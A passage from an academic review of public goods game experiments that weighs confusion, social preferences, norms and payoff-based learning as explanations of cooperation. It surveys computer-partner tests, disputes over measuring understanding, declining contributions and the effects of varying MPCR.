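These two studies had only 40 and 72 participants, and they compared people playing with computers to different people in earlier experiments. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) therefore had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the contribution table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers. Each player had 20 tokens, and the MPCR was 0.4. The experimenters told participants that each computer would contribute a random amount and that their decisions would affect only their own earnings.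 Before playing with computers, participants had to click a button to confirm that they understood who was in their group.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution across all rows | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Matched the average exactly in every row | 10% | 8% |

On average, people gave computers 89% as much as they gave other people. Of the 638 who cooperated conditionally with people, 550 did so with computers too. A fair-minded player who understood the game should cooperate conditionally with people and give computers nothing, but only 61 participants (7%) did this.

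The 7% figure depends on a strict rule, under which a player who halves her contributions when she faces computers still counts as a conditional cooperator with them. But the average contribution fell by only 0.8 tokens, so large drops can't have been common unless other players contributed much more with computers than with people.

Participants might also have copied their own earlier answers to save effort or appear consistent. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin tested this by changing the order of the two tables and by showing some people both at once. In every version, between 62% and 73% of participants cooperated conditionally with computers. Saving effort can't explain all the giving either. For 64 participants, every box in the table already contained a zero, so leaving it alone would have earned them the most from the computer game, but 70% of them changed at least one entry.

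However, giving six tokens cost a player only 3.6 tokens net, or roughly 14 to 18 Swiss centimes. Some participants may have understood the payoffs but not cared enough about so little money to enter zero in every row. This would weaken the evidence for confusion, but also the evidence for social preferences, because giving to people cost just as little.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin compared people's behaviour with their stated motives. Most participants either contributed when playing with computers or wrongly answered a direct question about the payoffs. More than half also said they mainly wanted to make as much money as possible. Someone with this aim who contributes in a one-shot game has probably misunderstood something, but in a repeated game they might instead be trying to encourage others to contribute.

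### Treating computers like people

People may also give to computers out of a habit or social norm they learned with other people. Someone who always pays her share of a restaurant bill may match her groupmates' contributions without asking who will receive the money. She could know that keeping her tokens pays more and still think matching is the proper way to play.

There is some evidence that people contribute to computers because they treat them as if they were human. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin cite a study in which people who agreed that they had done so also gave computers more. But a confused player who bases her choice on her groupmates' contributions might also agree with that statement.

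People also keep other social habits when they interact with machines. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025), about 2,000 people completed an online experiment. Half knew that the other players were bots, while the instructions for the other half called them "players". People still followed the crowd when they knew it consisted of bots. The experiment was not a social dilemma, so it shows only that telling people that they are playing with bots may not be enough to stop a social habit.

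Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply that this explanation does not justify the usual interpretation of the human experiments. If players can mistakenly apply a habit to computers, they can also mistakenly apply it to anonymous strangers they will never meet again. Researchers should not call giving to people a deliberate choice and giving to computers a mistake when the same players fill in almost the same table for both.

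This is a good argument against inferring concern for others from the table alone. But they also claim that giving to computers is inconsistent with any utility function, which goes too far. A player who dislikes breaking a norm, or wants to please the experimenter, can understand the payoffs and still prefer to give. The computer test can't distinguish this player from one who has misread the instructions.

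Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, found that people who closely matched the others' contributions did so only when it raised the group's total earnings. Confusion does not easily explain this, because a player who matched because she had misread the game would have no obvious reason to stop when matching no longer helped the group. Fallucchi and colleagues therefore think these players were following a norm.

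Researchers have also varied what players know about their partners. *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (2024) added bots that always cooperated to a prisoner's dilemma and told only some participants about them. The reasoning was that people who care about others should cooperate less once they learn that a partner is a bot. However, these players also learn that the bot will cooperate whatever they do, so self-interested players may defect more too. A drop in cooperation would therefore not by itself show that people had cared about their partners.

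In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new anonymous partner each time. Some played with other students and the rest with AI agents that acted fairly, selfishly or altruistically. In one setting the students knew whether a partner was a machine, and in the other they knew only that it might be. People often cooperate less with machines than with humans, which researchers call the machine penalty. Only the agents that acted fairly overcame it.

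The machine penalty shows that people can respond to whether their partner is human. But if they cooperated only to benefit another person, a machine's fairness should not matter to them when nobody collects its earnings. These agents also differ from the computers in Lausanne, which only drew random numbers. People may cooperate with a fair agent because they expect it to cooperate or because it seems to deserve cooperation, and neither reason requires them to misunderstand the payoffs.

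### Why subtraction can exaggerate the effect of confusion

Even if only confused players gave to computers, subtracting those contributions from contributions to people would not show how much people would give each other if they all understood the game. Suppose half of all players misread the payoffs and therefore give 10 tokens, whether their groupmates are people or computers. Suppose also that half of all players care enough about other people to give them 10 tokens. The two traits are unrelated, so a quarter of players have both, and nobody gives more than 10.

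When people play with computers, only the confused players give, and the average is 5 tokens. When they play with other people, the three quarters who are confused, caring or both give, and the average is 7.5. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves 2.5 tokens, so two thirds of the giving seems to come from confusion. But if an experimenter cleared up every misunderstanding, the half who care would still give, and the average would fall by only a third, from 7.5 to 5.

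The difference comes from players who are confused but also care about others. They would give for either reason, but subtraction counts all of their giving as confusion. The 89% in Lausanne therefore doesn't predict how far contributions would fall if everyone understood the game. To estimate that, researchers need to find out who understands the game, or teach it better.

### Asking players whether they understand

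Players may not know that they are confused. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, found that only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the decision. But someone who mistakes the group's return for her own probably thinks she understands the game. Struwe, Blanco and Walker also showed that contributions were not spread evenly over all possible amounts, as they would be if everyone chose at random. This rules out pure guessing, but not a shared misreading that leads many people to similar amounts.

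Asking people questions that have a correct answer produces much higher estimates of confusion. Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) tested 2,042 people in *Framing and misperception in public good experiments*. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, report that about 40% of them gave a wrong answer about how to maximize their own earnings, even though they had passed several quiz questions before playing. The mix of behavioural types also differed substantially between people who understood the game and those who did not.

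That study paid participants to answer six questions about what would earn a player the most and what would be best for the group. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) point out in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that people made mistakes about both. A selfish player who wrongly thinks that contributing earns her more will contribute too much, but a generous player who doesn't realize that her tokens help the group may keep them, so clearing up her confusion would raise her contribution.

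It is uncertain how confusion affects average contributions. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information. It concluded that mistakes do not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are. Errors can only raise the contributions of selfish players, who would otherwise give nothing, because nobody can give less than zero. But a player who would give 15 tokens if she understood the game could mistakenly give more or less.

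A link between misunderstanding and giving could arise because confusion makes people give, or because people who want to be fair pay less attention to which choice would earn them the most. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change what players understand and see whether their contributions change.

### Telling players which choice pays

Experimenters in Munich had 93 undergraduates play in groups of three, with 20 points each and an MPCR of 0.5. All of them read standard instructions. In their instructions, 45 also read that giving nothing would maximize their own income whatever the others did, that the group would earn the most if everyone gave everything, and that a player who gave more than the others would end up with less than the others did.

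| | Standard instructions | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot contribution | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Free riders | 13% | 18% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the one-shot game, students who had just read that giving would cost them money still gave 40% of their points. This is strong evidence that not having been told which choice pays the most isn't the only reason people give.

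This result does not show that confusion has no effect. With so few students, the experimenters could reliably detect only a drop of at least about 3.8 points in one-shot contributions, or 41% of what students gave under the standard instructions. They could easily have missed a drop of a quarter. The explanation also did not clearly improve understanding. Students who read it answered 81% of the control questions correctly, compared with 75% for the others, and this difference was not significant either. If the explanation taught students little, it could not have changed their contributions much, even if many of them were confused.

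### A compulsory quiz

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, combined better training with the computer test. Participants in both experiments received feedback on ten control questions and had to answer them correctly before continuing. To measure understanding, Wang and colleagues then told participants that the other group members had given 30 tokens in total, and asked how much they should give to maximize their own benefit. The correct answer is zero, and only 2.5% of participants in the first experiment and 4% in the second misunderstood.

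After this training, people gave significantly more to other people than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed significantly. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences are crucial when people play with each other, and that choices in these games do reveal motives. They suggested that people who gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

A significant difference shows that the partner mattered, but it doesn't rule out an important role for confusion. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin also found significant differences in both contributions and types, in a sample where participants gave computers 89% as much as they gave people. The two accounts differ on how much players who understand the game still give to each other, and why.

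If trained players give to computers because they follow a norm, some of them probably give to people for the same reason. Their choices would then reveal a motive, as Wang and colleagues maintain, but that motive need not be concern for what the other players earn.

### The dispute over who understood

Strømland and colleagues noticed that participants in the second experiment had also answered a question from the 2016 study by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West. The question was whether the contribution that maximizes a player's earnings in a round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, but 74% of participants answered incorrectly, even though they had passed the compulsory quiz. Only 4% misunderstood by the other measure, so at least 70% of participants passed that test but got this question wrong.

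Estimates of misunderstanding therefore depend heavily on the question:

| How researchers measured understanding | Share who misunderstood |
|---|---|
| Players said whether they had fully understood | 2.8% |
| Best contribution if the others give 30, after a compulsory quiz | 2.5% and 4% |
| A similar question, after several quiz questions | About 40% |
| Whether the best contribution depends on the others, after a compulsory quiz | 74% |

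Wang and colleagues considered the 2016 question not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. Strømland and colleagues reply that anyone who understands the game should be able to answer both questions. They also think the 2016 question detects an additional mistake, the belief that a player's contribution can influence what the others give in the same round. A player who believes this may know that giving zero is best once the others have given 30, but still think she should give to make them give more.

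Neither question is a perfect test. Someone can learn from the quiz that the answer is always zero without understanding why, so the 4% may be too low. The 74% may be too high, because a participant reading quickly could think the question is about her earnings, which do depend on what the others give. She might also think "should" is about fairness, although the wording refers to maximizing earnings.

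Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's answers to the 2016 question and their behavioural types. Strømland and colleagues object that 72 participants were too few to detect one. If 74% answered incorrectly, about 53 people failed and 19 passed. With groups of that size, researchers could reliably detect a difference in the share of conditional cooperators only if it was at least around 37 percentage points. The much larger 2017 study did find that types differed between people who understood the game and people who did not.

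Fosgaard and Wengström pointed out that Wang and colleagues credited their training for the low level of confusion, but had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback. Participants might have understood the game equally well without the extra training. Fosgaard and Wengström also noted that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers, which is surprising if hardly anyone was confused.

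Wang and colleagues answered both letters. In their *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024), they said experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. In their *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024), they also rejected confusion as an explanation of cooperation in these games.

Minimizing confusion is good advice for anyone measuring social preferences. But even if every participant in the new experiments understood the game, many in the decades of earlier experiments with shorter quizzes may not have, and those earlier experiments supplied most of the evidence for conditional cooperation. Experimenters also need a good test of understanding to tell whether they have minimized confusion, and the two sides disagree about what a good test is.

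### A design that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could assign some players to groups of people and others to groups of computers, and give half of each the standard instructions and the other half thorough training. Players who give for different reasons should then behave differently:

| Reason for giving | People, standard instructions | Computers, standard instructions | People, after training | Computers, after training |
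|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the payoffs | Gives | Gives | Keeps | Keeps |
| Cares about groupmates' earnings | Gives | Keeps | Gives | Keeps |
| Follows a habit or norm | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |

The Lausanne experiment included the two groups with standard instructions, and Wang and colleagues' study included the two with extra training. Comparing the two studies can't replace a single experiment with all four groups, because the participants and procedures differed.

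The last column separates habit from confusion, but only if the training works. The experimenter should test understanding with problems that the training did not cover. She could ask what a player should give to earn the most if the MPCR were 1.2. The answer is everything, so a player who has only memorized "zero" will get it wrong. She could also pay each player to predict how much more the others would give in the same round if that player gave five extra tokens. The correct answer is none. If she asked these questions after the game, they could not influence the contributions.

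She could also keep the computers and change only who receives their earnings. In one condition the money would go to real people, and in the other to nobody. The computers would choose contributions at random in both, so players would face the same decisions and have the same chance to misread them. Any difference in giving would then come from whether a person benefits. Katuščák and Miklánek ran the first condition, letting a computer draw the groupmates' contributions but still paying the groupmates.

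Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. In Munich, one-shot contributions had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. With that much variation, each of the four groups in the table would need about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two tokens out of 20 between any two groups. That is roughly 660 people in total, fewer than the 845 who took part in Lausanne.

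## Why contributions fall when the game is repeated

Contributions in the linear game typically start near half the endowment and fall by a few percentage points a round. One explanation is that players give slightly less than they expect others to give, so they all see lower contributions than they expected and expect less in the next round. The other is that players learn from their earnings that giving loses them money. Both processes can produce the same decline, so researchers have had to change the game to tell them apart.

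### Giving slightly less than the others

Contributions can fall even when nobody is a free rider and nobody learns anything new about the payoffs. Suppose everyone in a group gives 10 tokens in the first round, and then gives 80% of the previous round's average. They give 8 tokens in the second round, 6.4 in the third, 5.1 in the fourth and 1.3 in the tenth.

A free rider can start the same decline among players who match others exactly. In a group of four with three exact matchers and one player who never gives, each matcher sees two groupmates give as much as she does and one give nothing. Their average is two thirds of her own contribution, so each matcher's contribution falls from 10 tokens to 6.7, 4.4 and 3.0 over the next three rounds.

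### Learning from one's own earnings

In payoff-based learning, a player tries different contributions and keeps the changes that seem to raise her earnings. At an MPCR of 0.4, cutting her contribution from 10 tokens to 5 earns her 3 more. But if the other players cut their total by 10 tokens in the same round, she loses 4 from the shared account and ends up 1 token worse off. She may conclude that giving less was a mistake and raise her contribution again. Over many rounds the others' changes should partly cancel out, but she always gains 0.6 tokens from each extra token she keeps, so contributions drift down.

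The simplest versions of the two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the game:

| Change to the game | If players undercut the others | If players learn from earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups with the same MPCR | Same rate of decline | Slower decline |
| Show others' contributions but not earnings | Contributions fall | Little or no decline |
| Then show earnings as well | No change | Faster decline |
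| Hide the fact that other people are involved | No decline | Contributions fall |
| Put close matchers in a group together | Slower decline | Same rate of decline |
| Start the game again | A rise, if players expect a fresh start | No rise |

Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, whose own experiment is described below, report evidence on the fifth of these changes: experiments that grouped non-selfish players together commonly found that cooperation stayed high throughout. This would be expected if people respond to each other, but also if those who give a lot have not yet understood the payoffs, since a group of slow learners would keep giving too.

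### Beliefs and schedules in Zurich

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured both what people expected others to contribute and how they would respond. Using the strategy method, 140 students in Zurich filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others in their group. They also played ten rounds in groups of four that changed every round. In each round they guessed the others' average contribution and earned a small bonus for accuracy. A student's predicted contribution was the entry in her table for her guess.

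Contributions and beliefs fell in all six sessions, and contributions were almost always below beliefs. Students formed a new belief by moving part of the way from their old one towards what they had just seen:

new belief = 0.57 × old belief + 0.42 × others' last contribution + 0.1.

A student who expected 10 tokens and saw 5 would therefore expect about 7.9 in the next round.

Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to test whether beliefs or the students' tables drove the decline. When simulated players updated their beliefs in this way but contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When the players instead followed a mixture of their beliefs and the students' actual tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. So contributions fell because most people gave less than they expected others to give, and people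 lowered their expectations in response.

Differences between people had little effect on the decline. In one simulation, every player followed the average table, giving roughly 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave on average. If these players expect the last round's average to continue, their contributions fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, then level off at about 1.7. Simulations with the individual tables gave similar results for most of the game, but they also reproduced the continued fall in the last rounds. Free riders thus sped up the decline but were not necessary for it. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from ten-round games in groups of three that stayed together.

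The simulation's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation used weights that Fischbacher and Gächter had estimated from the same contributions it was meant to reproduce. Learning could also produce this pattern. If players gradually discover that giving costs them money, each will give less than she saw others give in the previous round, and players will expect less from others as they see contributions fall.

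The tables also predicted behaviour only moderately well. In the main estimate, a student contributed 0.24 tokens more for each extra token her table predicted, and 0.67 more for each extra token in her belief. When the 10% of students whose tables fitted no type were left out, the figure for the table rose to 0.44. The tables predicted contributions better in the last five rounds. Early on, students gave more than their tables implied, perhaps to encourage others to give, even though the groups changed every round.

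Better evidence against learning comes from the order of the tasks. Students filled in the table before the ten rounds in half of the sessions and afterwards in the other half, and the two groups' tables did not differ significantly. If the ten rounds had taught many students that giving never pays, more of those who played first should have entered zero everywhere. Of about 70 students in each group, 18 of those who played first did so, compared with 14 of those who filled in the table first.

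### Schedules that change during the game

Comparing people's tables of conditional choices before and after repeated play assumes that they would reveal any learning in a table they saw only once. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) instead asked 134 people for new conditional choices in each of ten rounds of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, with partners changing at random. Each player had 100 tokens and could send 0, 50 or 100 to the other, who received three times that amount. Everyone stated how they would respond to each possible first move.

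About two thirds of participants began as conditional cooperators. Only 30% of those who at first matched every possible move exactly still chose that strategy most often in the last five rounds, while 77% of those who began by always defecting remained defectors. Most of the change came from exact matchers becoming unconditional defectors, and hardly anyone moved the other way.

Falling expectations alone cannot explain the decline. Second movers choose a response to each given move by the first mover, so a player with a stable preference for matching that move should keep the same responses however pessimistic she becomes. People who expected others to reward generosity were more likely to cooperate conditionally themselves, but with beliefs held constant, the odds of a conditionally cooperative strategy still fell by about 16% per round.

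A reciprocal player might have become less willing to match because she learned that other people would exploit her if they moved second. To test this, the experimenters told some first movers their partner's full set of responses. This made no detectable difference, so Andreozzi and colleagues think learning about the game played a larger role. They could not rule out strategic behaviour, because each session had only about 22 people and players might meet again. Some may have wanted to seem cooperative until near the end.

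This result makes it harder to identify confused players from their first answers. The players who changed the most had begun with a clear reciprocal strategy, rather than the erratic choices that might be expected from people who need to learn the payoffs.

### The black box

Experimenters can isolate payoff-based learning by hiding the social setting. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), Burton-Chellew and West used a method from their earlier work in which people play a public goods game without knowing it. They told 216 participants in Oxford that a virtual "black box" would take any coins they put in and produce an output, using a fixed formula plus an element of chance. The chance element was in fact the other players' contributions. Participants had 20 coins in each of 16 rounds and saw the output after every round. When asked afterwards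 what the experiment was about, most mentioned risk, gambling or investment, and at most five mentioned anything social.

Burton-Chellew and West expected people to learn faster when their earnings depended more on their own choices. They called this share a player's influence. With n players and an MPCR of m, a player's own choice can change her earnings by up to 1 − m times her endowment, and the others' choices can change them by up to m(n − 1) times that amount. Her influence is therefore

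(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(n − 1)].

| Group size | MPCR | Influence | Contributions over 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended just above 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended just above 50% |

In the first condition, contributions fell steeply even though no player could have been disappointed in her groupmates. In the other two conditions, people learned nothing on average, because changes in other players' contributions hid what their own contributions cost them. The result for groups of 12 comes from only six groups, because each 12-person session formed one group.

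People in the standard game know the payoff rule, so they may not need to learn by trial and error. But Nax (2016) reports that in experiments that gave players increasing amounts of information, the key features of black-box learning were still present when players had full information.

### The decline across 237 published games

If the same learning occurs in ordinary experiments, contributions should fall faster in games where players have more influence. Burton-Chellew and West tested this on 237 games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants in total. Contributions did fall faster in smaller groups and at lower MPCRs, and the influence formula predicted the rate of decline better than group size and the MPCR did as separate variables.

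The 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas fits this pattern. Contributions fell steeply at an MPCR of 0.3, where influence was 44% in groups of four and 21% in groups of ten. They hardly changed at an MPCR of 0.75, where influence was only 10% and 4%, respectively.

Concern for fairness could also explain a faster decline at a low MPCR. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people match others' contributions only if β, their dislike of being ahead, is at least 1 − m, where m is the MPCR. Fewer people therefore match others when the MPCR is low. Burton-Chellew and West ruled this out by assuming that the mix of types stays the same whatever the MPCR. Strategy-method studies with different MPCRs have found similar shares of conditional cooperators, which gives this assumption some support.

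The effect of group size is harder to explain with fairness, because the 1 − m threshold is the same in a group of three and a group of 30. A player who cares about the total benefit might persist longer in a large group, where each token helps more people. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this idea, and influence predicted the rate of decline better than any of them. They also tried 14 combinations of group size, MPCR and round, and even the best-fitting one predicted the decline less well than influence did.

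Contributions also fell faster in experiments that showed players their groupmates' earnings. A player who sees that low contributors earn more can learn from their example, even when her own earnings are too noisy to learn from. How much she influences her own earnings should then matter less, and it did. But a list of earnings may also make unfairness more visible, so a fair-minded player might react more strongly to it than to a list of contributions.

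The same study includes ten games with an MPCR above 1, in which each player earned the most by giving everything. The 255 participants began by contributing 66% on average, and they moved towards full contribution faster when they had more influence, although the changes were small. Players who always gave slightly less than the last average would have moved away from full contribution.

### Showing earnings or contributions

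Most experiments show players both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings, so a fall in contributions could be a response to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two. They had 616 students in Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, and varied only what players saw after each round:

| Information after each round | Groups | Decline per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
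|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | About 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell about 1.5 points a round faster in groups that saw both contributions and earnings than in groups that saw only contributions. This is the most informative comparison because a player who understands the game can calculate her earnings from the contributions, so seeing them as well should make no difference. Contributions also fell faster in groups that saw only their earnings, but that result is less conclusive by itself because those players could have worked out what the others gave.

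Burton-Chellew and Guérin's estimates are too imprecise to support their claim that seeing others' contributions has a negligible effect. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing (95% confidence interval from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 slower). A difference of 2.2 points would be larger than the estimated effect of showing earnings. Seeing one's earnings each round might also focus attention on money without teaching anything about the payoffs.

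Players' behaviour with computers helps to rule out disappointment with groupmates as an alternative explanation. Each participant played one round with computers that chose at random before the repeated game, and another afterwards. Average contributions in these rounds fell from 41% to between 27% and 35%, and they fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with human groupmates should not make anyone less generous to a computer. But even people who had received no feedback contributed 9 percentage points less the second time, perhaps because they had reread the instructions or thought more about the game.

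The second computer round also suggests that people had not simply learned to give nothing. In groups that saw only their earnings, contributions had fallen to 18% by the last round with people, but members then gave at least 27% on average when playing with computers. This is possibly because random computers would give about half of their tokens, far more than the human groupmates were giving by then. If so, contributions with people fell partly because members were responding to others' low contributions, whether out of fairness or a mistaken belief that matching pays.

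### What simple learning leaves unexplained

In *Confusion and Reinforcement Learning in Experimental Public Good Games*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2009) compared a limited-information game with the standard one and reached a different conclusion from the Oxford experiment. In the limited-information game, reinforcement learning, in which people repeat choices that have paid well, produced a decline in average contributions that looked like the usual one. But from individuals' contributions in the standard game, they estimated that learning accounted for only 41% of the decline there.

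The abstract of the revised paper, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, does not give that percentage. It concludes that simple learning cannot produce the pattern of contributions usually attributed to conditional cooperators, and that confusion and learning do not fully explain the decline.

This need not conflict with the analysis of 237 games, because learning could explain why contributions fall faster in some games than in others while something else contributes to the fall in all of them. For instance, suppose conditional cooperation lowers contributions by 1 point per round in every game, and learning lowers them by a further 0 to 3 points, depending on the game. Influence will then predict the differences between games very well, but in games where players cannot learn, the whole fall will come from conditional cooperation.

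The remaining 59% may have causes other than social preference. Reinforcement learning is only one model of how people learn, and players in the standard game can also reason about the payoff rule or copy successful groupmates. A self-interested player who thinks that her best contribution depends on what others give would also lower her contributions as theirs fell.

### The restart effect

Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions rise again when a repeated game that seemed to be over restarts. Fischbacher and Gächter cite this restart effect as evidence against a pure learning explanation, because a player who has learned that giving loses money should not forget it when the experimenter announces more rounds. A conditional cooperator might give more after the restart because she expects the others to give more too. The 80% rule alone does not predict the rise, though, because the last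 average she saw was low.

Strategy could also explain why contributions rise again after a restart. A self-interested player who gives only to encourage others to give will stop by the last round, but a restart gives her more rounds in which to benefit from their contributions, so she starts giving again.

*The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (2022) replicated the rise in contributions after a restart. The effect disappeared when contributions were invisible, so that nobody could influence their groupmates, but it still occurred when people knew they were playing with computers that reproduced human decisions.

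The first result fits the strategic explanation well. It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation, because a player who knows that nobody can see a fresh start may not expect her groupmates to make one, and so may give little herself. Asking players what they expected just before and just after the restart would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The result with computers is harder to reconcile with concern for others. Payoff-based learning doesn't predict it either, because people should have learned from the earlier rounds to give computers less. Some players may have thought that early contributions would lead the computers to give more later. Such players could give less as the end of the ten rounds approached and still believe that giving is profitable at the start of a game.

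## Do contributions follow the benefit to others, or norms and wording?

Players who know that giving costs them money may still give for different reasons. A player who cares about what the others earn should give more when each token benefits them more, but a player who follows a rule such as "give half" need not change her contribution. Experimenters can therefore learn about motives by changing how much a token is worth to the other players.

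Raising the MPCR should have a large effect on altruists. In a group of four with an MPCR of m, a token costs its giver 1 − m and brings the other three players 3m between them. An altruist gives if she values their money at a fraction a of her own, where

a ≥ (1 − m)/(3m).

This threshold is 0.5 at an MPCR of 0.4 and about 0.08 at 0.8. Anyone who values a dollar for the others at between 8 and 50 cents should therefore switch from keeping everything to giving everything as the MPCR rises from 0.4 to 0.8. But contributing by mistake also loses less money at a higher MPCR, so selfish players who make mistakes should give more too.

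### Separating the cost from the benefit

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, changed the two separately. They asked 32 American undergraduates to divide 25 tokens in ten different one-shot games, without telling them what anyone else had done, and threw a die to choose the game that counted. A kept token always earned 5 cents. A contributed token returned either 2 or 4 cents to its giver, so giving it cost her 3 cents or 1 cent, and it paid each of the other players a different amount. In groups of four, the average contributions were:

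| Each other player receives | Giver gets back 2 cents | Giver gets back 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 4.9 | 10.7 |
| 4 cents | – | 10.6 |
| 6 cents | 10.5 | 14.3 |

Contributions more than doubled along the top row, where only the cost of giving changed, and down the first column, where giving cost the same but helped the others more. Neither carelessness nor warm glow explains the increase down the column, since neither depends on what other people receive.

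Some results fit altruism less well. When the giver got back 4 cents, raising the others' return from 2 to 4 cents did not change contributions. Students also gave more when the benefit went to one person instead of three. They contributed 7.7 tokens when each token brought a single partner 6 cents, but 4.9 when it brought three people 2 cents each, although the cost and the total benefit were the same.

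Goeree and colleagues then fitted a model that combines altruism with the logit rule for mistakes. They estimated a at 0.10, so the average student would give up at most 10 cents to bring the others a dollar. A player with this level of concern who never made a mistake would give everything in three of the ten games and nothing in the other seven.

The model therefore attributes most of the giving to error, and uses altruism to explain why contributions rise with the benefit to others. It predicts a contribution of 6.4 tokens when everyone, including the giver, receives 2 cents per token, and 13.1 when everyone receives 4 cents. Without altruism (a = 0) but with the same error rate, the predictions fall only to 5.4 and 9.6. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that this error may include motives they left out.

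### Different people, different returns

Two of these games are ordinary public goods games, in which the same students gave 20% of their tokens at an MPCR of 0.4 and 42% at an MPCR of 0.8. Struwe, Blanco and Walker found no comparable increase in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, in which each person contributed once, at one MPCR.

The main comparisons covered 716 people in groups of four, from the British public and from students in Austria. With the same endowment, people gave 0.7 percentage points less at an MPCR of 0.8 than at 0.4 (95% confidence interval from 6.4 points less to 5.0 more). In a third condition, the experimenters doubled the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 but halved the endowment, so that full cooperation paid each player the same as it did at 0.4. Contributions were 4.7 points higher than at 0.4 (from 0.9 lower to 10.3 higher).

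Struwe, Blanco and Walker say that they can exclude effects as small as 8 points. This is right for the comparison with equal endowments, but the interval for the other comparison includes an increase of 10 points. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the altruism estimates. In the American experiment, 21 of the 32 students had an estimated a between 0.08 and 0.5, so they should have switched from keeping everything to giving everything.

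People's expectations did not change with the MPCR either. On average, they expected the others to give between 39% and 49%, close to what people actually gave. These unchanged expectations could explain why conditional cooperators did not give more when the MPCR was higher, but an altruist should give more when the return is higher, whatever she expects from the others. People who said they wanted to increase social welfare gave about 24 points more than those who did not, but this gap was not significantly larger when their tokens did twice as much good.

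In a second study, four other people also benefited from each group's contributions but could not contribute. Doubling the MPCR again made no significant difference to contributions, although the confidence intervals were wider. In one version, the beneficiaries could pay to raise the return, and 62 of their 80 groups paid enough to raise it to the maximum of 0.8. Contributors paired with those 62 groups did not give significantly more than the rest.

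The results may conflict because people find it hard to judge a return on its own. Someone who sees only an MPCR of 0.8 may not know whether that is high. The American students had all ten games in one handout and could compare them before submitting their answers. They changed 18% of their choices, and more than half of the students changed at least one. But people who see several returns side by side may also guess that the experimenter wants them to respond to the differences.

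This cannot be the whole explanation if people also respond when they see only one game. Struwe, Blanco and Walker cite two studies of single decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, both of which found much more cooperation when mutual cooperation paid more. But players in that game cannot choose to give about half regardless of the return. Other public goods experiments have found differences of 17 to 30 points in the first round of a repeated game, but those players knew more rounds would follow.

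An experimenter could test whether comparison matters by describing both games to half of the participants and only one game to the rest. A coin toss would decide which game each person who read about both would play. Everyone would make a single decision, so if only the people who had read about both games responded to the MPCR, the reason would be either the comparison itself or a guess about what the experimenter wanted.

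### Matching others only when it helps

Researchers can also test whether people follow a rule by creating situations where following it would hurt everyone. Fallucchi and colleagues did this at the University of East Anglia with 148 people, who filled in contribution tables for four games. One was the standard linear game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In another, a player earned the most by contributing 7 tokens instead of zero, whatever the others gave.

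Suppose the others each give 3 tokens in this second game. A player who matches them instead of giving 7 loses 48 pence and costs each of the others £1.60. If the others each give 15, matching them instead of giving 7 costs her £1.92 but brings each of them £3.20. A player who matches out of habit will probably match in both cases.

In the linear game, 40 of the 148 people closely matched the others' average contribution. In the second game, these 40 people typically gave 7 tokens until the others gave more than 7, then matched them. In a third game, the contribution that earned a player the most fell from 9 tokens to 4 as the others gave more. Most of the 40 lowered their contributions accordingly at first, then switched to matching the others once doing so helped the group. Only two of the 40 systematically made choices that left everyone worse off in all three new games.

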